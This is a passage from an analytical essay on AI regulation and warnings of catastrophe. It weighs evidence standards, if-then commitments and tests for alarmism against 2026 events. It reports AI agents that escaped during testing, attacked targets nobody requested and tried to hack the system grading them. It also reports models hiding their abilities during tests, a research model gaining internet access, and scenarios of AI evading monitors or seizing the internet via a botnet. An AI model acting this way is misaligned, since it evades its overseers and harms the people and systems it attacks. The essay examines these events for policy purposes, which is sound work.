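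A California court can modify or dissolve an injunction if the facts or the law have materially changed. The nonprofits have to persuade the judge to grant the order, but once it was in force the burden would shift to the developers, who would have to persuade the judge to lift it. They would be in much the same position as applicants for a licence, except that they would be applying to a judge with no technical staff and no published standard for control. Even people who agree with the suit therefore have a reason to prefer legislation.

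### How much evidence regulation needs

Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty behind all these proposals the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act on early and limited evidence, their rules may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared for the harm and it may be too late to prevent it. AI makes the dilemma worse because its capabilities can change faster than researchers can study them.

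*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should draw on evidence and produce more of it. The paper recommends that governments encourage testing before release, require more transparency about safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers who look for faults. It also recommends that policymakers state clearly what counts as credible evidence and ask how much danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with other tools.

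Their influence on the law is easy to trace. The three leaders of the California working group, Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, co-wrote the paper. The opening findings of SB 53, like New York's, refer to building a "robust and transparent evidence environment". On this view, a disclosure law is the first stage of regulation, because it gives legislators the facts they need to decide on the next.

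Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that a high standard of evidence for regulation is not neutral, because it leads people to neglect harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent, however serious. The evidence is also lopsided because companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. Industries have also used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and oil companies did in the 1980s, when scientists already had good reasons for concern.

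The comparison with tobacco shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who demands evidence is doing so. By 1965 researchers had large studies of deaths among smokers, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about permanent loss of control over AI. The argument about who holds the evidence is stronger, because a legislature that waits for proof of danger before compelling disclosure may never get it if the proof is in undisclosed documents.

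The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first aim to find and study risks. They list 15 goals for doing so, many of which Bommasani and colleagues could accept. Both groups would support laws like SB 53, but they disagree about what to do while evidence is still being gathered. Under the threshold rule for unequal errors, weak evidence is enough to justify disclosure, which costs a large developer very little, but not enough to justify a halt.

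In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. They expect this to leave time to notice problems and correct them. They therefore favour preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong, which they call resilience, over restricting who may build powerful AI. Better defences for computer networks, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and support for open research would all help whether or not the worst forecasts are right. They argue that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and leave everyone exposed if one of them fails.

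This is a good argument about many dangers. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network may use a stolen model, a foreign one or none at all, and a well-defended network helps against every kind of attacker. The July attack fits the argument less well. Hugging Face's defences and its warning to OpenAI both mattered, which supports the case for resilience. But the agents got out while OpenAI was testing them, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection.

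Resilience also depends on people still being in charge after the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a superintelligence beyond all human control is unlikely enough that policy should not centre on it. The licence would mostly impose delay if they are right, but if they are wrong, resilience fails in the one case where recovery is impossible. Their own advice to choose policies that work across different forecasts therefore supports combining resilience with a limited check on the most dangerous training runs, rather than choosing either one alone.

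### Acting when the evidence arrives

One way out of the dilemma is to agree in advance on what evidence would justify a measure, and start the measure only when that evidence appears. Holden Karnofsky (2024) calls such agreements "if-then commitments" in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. In his main example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get it to do so. People who disagree about when such a model will exist, or whether it ever will, can still agree on the commitment, because a sceptic expects never to have to act on it.

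In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below it. The frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI work on the same principle. Amodei applies a version of it to legislation. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so fixed rules might have missed the worst of them. Anthropic therefore supported transparency first, and binding rules once the evidence was strong enough. He now thinks it is, and says that still stricter rules may be needed if AI comes to resemble weapons material more than aircraft.

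A measure of this kind works only if the warning comes early enough. Suppose that a model's score on some dangerous ability doubles every four months and that it could do great harm at a score of 80. A trigger at 40 gives four months' warning. If testers measure the ability every three months, they may notice three months late, and if officials then need two months to respond, the measure takes effect a month after the score reaches 80. A trigger at 20 gives eight months' warning, which leaves three months to spare after the same delays. But an earlier trigger also causes more false alarms, because it goes off for models that would have levelled out at 30.

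Real delays have been longer than in this example. METR concluded only in November that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research in July. Legislation takes even longer. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect about 18 months later. The score in the example would have grown more than twentyfold in that time. Amodei worries that the first steps policymakers are now taking are at least a year behind the technology.

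Some dangers may give no usable warning. A model that hides its abilities during tests would not set off the trigger, and AISI's results suggest that such concealment is becoming easier. Incident reports help only if something goes wrong on a small scale first, but most categories in California's definition of an incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so the report would come too late to prevent that harm. A trigger for loss of control should include escapes that hurt nobody.

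The other weakness is that whoever made the promise can withdraw it. Anthropic reportedly dropped its policy's commitments to stop unilaterally, when stronger models had made those commitments more likely to matter. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its published framework, but it may rewrite the framework first. Companies have a legitimate reason to want this freedom. Amodei says that in Anthropic's experience, a fixed list of requirements could easily mean that 95% of the effort goes into things that matter very little.

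Legislators could deal with the delay by enacting the licence now but having it take effect only when the evidence warrants it, for instance when outside testers find that a model can evade its monitors in a realistic setting without being told to. Supporters would get a rule that does not need another 18 months of debate, and opponents would bear no burden unless the danger became more concrete. Legislators would still have to decide what happens when the tests are inconclusive. If the licence starts only once testers have shown that a model can evade its monitors, the developer benefits from any test that finds nothing, even a bad one. Starting the licence unless the developer has shown that its model cannot evade them would give the developer a reason to pay for good tests.

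## Alarmism and justified caution

Even a rule that takes effect when the evidence arrives depends on someone giving a warning and on others judging whether to believe it. Critics of warnings about AI often call them alarmism. The word is useful if it means a warning whose confidence or proposed remedy goes beyond what its reasons support, because people can check for that fault.

Unfounded reassurance is the same fault as alarmism, but in the other direction. It means telling people that they are safe, or need not act, with more confidence than the reasons support. For example, a developer might say that a new model must be harmless because the last one was.

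### What alarmism is not

Alarmism is different from pessimism. A researcher who expects AI to end in disaster may have weighed the evidence carefully and favour only modest measures. A campaigner who privately thinks everything will be fine can still be alarmist, for example by describing a minor fault as the start of an AI takeover in order to win a vote.

Tone is also a poor guide to whether a warning is alarmist. Someone who sees flames has good reason to shout "fire", while a calmly worded report that puts the chance of extinction at 7.3% is alarmist if nothing supports the figure.

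People also confuse alarmism with having been wrong. Suppose an expert correctly gives each of ten unrelated dangers a 10% chance. The chance that none of them occurs is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so if none does, that is poor evidence that the expert exaggerated. With 50 such dangers, the chance that none occurs is only about 0.5%, so listeners could reasonably doubt the expert's figures after that many misses. Warnings can also prevent the harm they predict. If engineers repair a fault because a colleague warned of an explosion, the colleague may look foolish when nothing explodes.

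### Five tests

People can judge whether someone who warns of a risk is too confident by asking how the harm would come about, how good the evidence is, and whether any finding would change the speaker's mind. They can judge the proposed remedy by asking what harm it might do and whether a lighter measure would be enough. The same questions apply to claims that there is little to worry about.

| Test | Question for someone who warns | Question for someone who reassures |
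|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How would the harm come about? | What would prevent it? |
| Confidence | Is the claim any surer than the evidence allows? | Is there evidence of safety, or only no proof of danger? |
| Opposite consequences | What harm might the remedy do? | What harm might come from doing nothing? |
| Proportion | Would a lighter measure work as well? | Would an inexpensive precaution still be worth taking? |
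| Withdrawal | What finding would end the warning? | What finding would be a reason to worry? |

The questions about opposite consequences and proportion come from Hansson's tests and the precautionary principle. The question about withdrawal addresses a different mistake, which some campaigners make when they treat a model's misbehaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Models do sometimes recognise tests, so good behaviour may be weak evidence of safety, but good and bad behaviour cannot both be evidence of danger.

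A campaigner who would become more worried if a model misbehaved in a test should become less worried if it behaves well. Suppose the campaigner thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and a 25% chance that it will misbehave in the test. If misbehaviour would raise the estimate of danger to 50%, good behaviour has to lower it to 10%, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. Someone whose estimate would rise after either result should already have a higher one. Developers make the opposite mistake if they count every clean test as evidence of safety and every incident as a lesson that has made their models safer.

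A warning can fail one test badly and pass the others, and even a thoroughly alarmist warning may turn out to be true. The tests show how much someone should rely on the speaker's reasons.

### Whether a warning must describe the path

Sceptics often focus on how an AI system could wipe out humanity. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming them, or by changing their environment. Present AI does none of these things to people. It depends on them for energy and chips, it cannot hunt them, and its effect on the climate depends on what people build.

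Before AI could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Richards and colleagues describe each step as a checkpoint where people could intervene. They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally destroy less intelligent ones. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction, which killed many species more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues accept some research on extinction from AI, but don't think the danger deserves the same priority as pandemics or nuclear war.

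One reply to demands for an exact path to extinction is that people can foresee a defeat without foreseeing the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a game against the chess champion Garry Kasparov. An ordinary player can't predict Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as he does, but can still confidently predict that Kasparov will win. By this reasoning, the demand can't be met, because nobody could know exactly how a more intelligent opponent would win.

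The comparison with Kasparov is a good reply to a demand for exact moves, but the prediction that he will win has a lot of evidence behind it. He has won a great many games, he wants to win, and in chess his win is the other player's loss. Someone who predicts defeat by AI needs comparable reasons to think that it will be far more capable than people in the ways that matter, and that its aims will conflict with theirs. Even a champion can lose if he starts without his queen and both rooks, and Richards and colleagues in effect argue that an AI without factories or robots would start at a similar disadvantage.

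A superintelligence might obtain more by persuading people to help it. Richards and colleagues suggest teaching people to resist manipulation, as companies already do against fraudulent emails. That would help against today's systems, but it is doubtful that it would work against one far more persuasive than any human. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* adds that most of the proposed checkpoints come after a superintelligence exists, when it might be able to earn money on financial markets and shape public opinion. The safest checkpoint is therefore before anyone builds one. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sceptical of the danger, likewise advised against building a malevolent, tamper-proof computer.

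The licence would be a checkpoint of this kind. People who rely on checkpoints for reassurance should want someone to have the power to stop developers there.

A warning can therefore meet the test of mechanism without predicting each move, as long as it explains why the main steps are credible.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but at first released only a version less than a tenth of its full size. The company explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

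Many researchers thought that OpenAI was seeking publicity and making it harder for others to check its work. By August the computer scientists Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen had built a copy of similar size with about $50,000 of computing. If two people could do that, a spammer with money could too, so delaying the release gave less protection than it seemed to.

OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 still holds up well under the tests. The mechanism for harm was obvious, because people can use a machine that writes fluent text to write lies. OpenAI said it was not sure its decision was right, called it an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. Withholding the model slowed some research, but only for nine months, and it gave others time to study how to detect machine-written text. Journalists were much less careful when their headlines called the model too dangerous to release.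 In February 2019 nobody knew how people would use GPT-2, even though it looks harmless beside today's models.

### The charge of fearmongering

*Nature*'s 2023 editorial complaining of fearmongering itself warned about the effects of talking about extinction. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editors feared that such talk would drive nations to race for AI, which would attract investment and weaken calls for regulation. They also feared that a narrow group of executives and technologists would dominate the debate. Both mechanisms are plausible, so the editorial passes the first test.

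*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* concludes that the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms is largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the paper argues that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. It also points out that Governor Newsom signed several California bills on present harms such as deepfakes in 2024, the year he vetoed SB 1047, so the debate about catastrophe hardly stopped him from acting on other dangers. One of the paper's seven co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but readers can check the evidence for themselves.

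Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individuals. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and summaries about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

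Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they still considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

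Experiments with a few headlines cannot show the effects of years of coverage, and these experiments concerned individual opinion rather than institutions. Richards and colleagues' argument is stronger when applied to institutions. Governments pass a limited number of laws and researchers have limited time, so attention to one danger may reduce attention to another. Rules written for one danger can also obstruct work on another. For example, limiting the open release of models might keep them from escaping control but also make them harder for outsiders to examine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against a simple claim that individuals are being distracted, but notes that the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' priorities remains an open question.

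Warnings about extinction may also do less to mobilise people than campaigners hope. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, report that such messages have not produced sustained public action. People find it hard to think about their own deaths or to grasp exponential growth, and their concern rises more when they hear about lost jobs or damage to relationships and mental health. But if campaigners respond by using jobs to win support for a licence meant to prevent a loss of control, that support may not last once legislators ask what the licence would do for employment.

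### "Doomerism"

Critics use "doomerism", usually as an insult, for the view that AI will probably bring disaster. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that doomerism had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also criticised the later swing towards talk of AI's opportunities. He wrote that fashion does not affect the technology, and that people were considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023.

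Religious language can put listeners off, but Amodei's objection to the pessimists' reasoning matters more than their tone. He thought they tacitly assumed that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong forum discussion of his essay, a commenter replied that the pessimists had carefully argued for this conclusion, not simply assumed it.

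The commenter's correction is fair if the arguments exist, but they may still be unsound. The July attack on Hugging Face gives the pessimists some support. In September Amodei himself said the agents in that attack had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Agents can evidently be single-minded during a task, but this doesn't show that a model would keep one goal across all its tasks.

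### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI over the previous three years, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

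Some of Coxon's claims were stronger than his reasons supported. He predicted without qualification that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and transform any field overnight. His account of the companies is better supported, because he worked at both and two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon considered the safety work inadequate against competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

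That is a good argument for some kind of outside rule, but not for any particular one. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. To justify the bill, he would need evidence that a pause would reduce the danger, which a resignation cannot provide.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His decade ends in 2036, but Coxon's date is 2030. If the danger were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% chance by 2036 would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger's reply therefore supports Coxon's date less than readers might assume.

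Hubinger presented the figure as his own opinion, so he did not claim more certainty than he had. But his post gave no calculation that others could check, and such estimates depend heavily on how people divide up the possibilities. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. This statement is more useful to legislators, because he is in a position to know and they can ask the company for its plan. The lack of a plan is a strong reason not to build a superintelligence yet, but a weaker reason to stop every model slightly better than today's.

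Sceptics had long doubted that people in the industry believed their own warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if industry leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Coxon did leave, but those who stay can give a reason consistent with their warnings: closing one company would not reduce the danger if rivals would simply carry on. This reason also suits anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job, so those who give it should support rules that bind every company.

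Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published a few days after Coxon resigned, called for slower AI progress for two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly helped to build the next ones. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

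This warning describes a mechanism in much more detail than Hubinger's, and the first step has already happened. The doubtful step is from breaking into a few systems to keeping control of the whole internet, because defenders will have better models too. Amodei called this scenario a worry rather than a forecast, which suits the evidence. The warning can also be checked because it includes dates. Testers could measure whether the models available from March to September 2027 can spread through a large simulated network and resist removal. If the models came nowhere close to doing so, Amodei would have good reason to revise his estimate.

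He proposes moderate remedies. He wants companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He compared studying the danger with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. This change of view counts in his favour under the test of withdrawal, because he gave his reason and others can check that models have changed.

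In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But outsiders cannot check what a company believes, so a commitment to stop if a test produced a specified result would be more useful.

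### Whose interests a warning serves

Some critics suspect that companies warn about AI to make their products seem powerful or to shape regulation in their favour. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a careful version of this argument. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that its rivals would have to adopt tests and audits it already had. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. Quartz similarly read Amodei's January essay as partly an attempt to position his company.

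A warning is weaker evidence of danger when the person giving it stands to gain, but it still isn't evidence of safety. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A company that gains from warnings would give one 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 13%. An employee who gives up a career to speak out might do so 30% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. That warning should raise the estimate to 40%. These figures are illustrative, and an employee can gain fame by resigning, but they show why Coxon's statement carries more weight than a company's press release.

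The theory that warnings are marketing is also hard to square with how companies usually behave. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down the dangers of their products. A company that wants to avoid regulation also takes a risk by frightening legislators. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be odd if the company were trying to spread fear. Sceptics can have interests too. Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay, is a vice-president at Google. Whatever their interests, his argument about checkpoints and Amodei's about botnets both deserve answers.

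The argument about interests works better against the proposed remedies than against the warning. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators working inside Anthropic. He says the company offers entry-level employees around $400,000, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs there. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Without such enforcement, Karpf expects something closer to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. He therefore wants the government to regulate the industry instead of trusting it to regulate itself. His criticism is a reason to make Amodei's proposals stricter, not to ignore the warning.

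### Vance's case against regulation

JD Vance, the American vice-president, used the argument about interests to reach the opposite conclusion. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. When a large company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

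These are real drawbacks of regulation that supporters of the licence need to answer. A large developer can afford years of applications to an outside body, but a new competitor may not. Vance also said that not all safety concerns should be dropped, so he did not claim that AI was harmless.

But reasons to fear regulation don't show that AI is safe. To reassure people about loss of control, Vance needed to explain what would prevent it, or why competition would make developers more careful. His argument supports exempting small companies and keeping reviews short. Anyone who uses it to reject all checks on training should explain how the industry would have dealt with the Hugging Face attack if Hugging Face had not noticed it, and what sort of incident would justify a rule.

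### A pause and a week of outages

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company was slowing some of its work because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI reported in November that it had gone further, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

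A sceptic could point to another motive for the pause, since a company that needs its computers for customers loses less by halting some training. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported nine days before the pause that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. In the same week, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals.

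Even so, the pause passes the tests whatever the motive. It responded to an actual failure, in which a model got past a barrier that OpenAI relied on. The pause lasted 11 days and applied to the systems concerned, and training could resume once the company had strengthened its containment. The lack of a disaster afterwards doesn't show that the pause was alarmist, because one purpose of stopping was to find out how serious the failure was. The episode also gives little support for a much longer halt, since OpenAI found a fix it considered good enough within two weeks.

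The outages of November 2026 are a simpler case. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. Many people wondered whether AI was involved. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

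Anyone who announced that AI had attacked the country therefore failed the test of confidence, although the suspicion was natural after the summer's incidents. Claiming that AI had nothing to do with any of the outages would also be too strong. Organisations were hurrying to repair security flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the agency's outage. The justified response was to investigate the causes and take more care with urgent repairs, which would be sensible even if no AI system had misbehaved.

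### False alarms and trust

Even a well-founded warning may turn out to be a false alarm, and people may then pay less attention to the next one. The best evidence for this comes from weather forecasting. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

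False alarms do not always make people less likely to heed later warnings. In 1996, South Carolina officials ordered people to leave the coast ahead of two hurricanes that both came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (1998), by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, reported that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left before the second hurricane. Residents seem to have understood that hurricanes change course.

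How forecasters word a warning can also matter. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which volunteers decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change their decisions, but telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow advice.

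People receive many storm warnings and learn within hours whether each was right, but a warning of permanent loss of control over AI may refer to the next ten years, and nobody can build up a record of such events. The findings are still a reason to state a probability and to describe a precaution as a precaution. If an expert says "this will happen" and no harm comes, listeners have every reason to feel misled and may ignore the next warning, even if it is much better founded. They have no such reason if the expert said there was a 10% chance. Similarly, a campaigner who exaggerates one danger to win support for the licence may make it harder to win support for later measures.

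### Whether forecasters exaggerated AI's progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) used 18 months of forecasts to check a claim often made by people who dismiss warnings about AI, that the industry exaggerates how fast the technology improves. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

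AI has improved at mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. It seems to have solved one in September 2026. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd's forecasts were also too slow. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

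This counts heavily against the reassurance that AI will improve slowly. Legislators who put off a decision for that reason would have been wrong over these 18 months. The faster progress also gives some support to Amodei's worry about short deadlines, since a danger that depends on a model's abilities may arrive sooner than most forecasters expect.

Todd scored forecasts of AI abilities, use and revenue, not predictions of harm. A model can become excellent at mathematics without developing any tendency to escape control. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, so rapid progress in tests has not yet brought equally rapid change outside them. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. The scenario's forecast of the speed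 of progress was unusually accurate, but what a superhuman AI would then do to people is a separate prediction, and the events that would test it have not happened.
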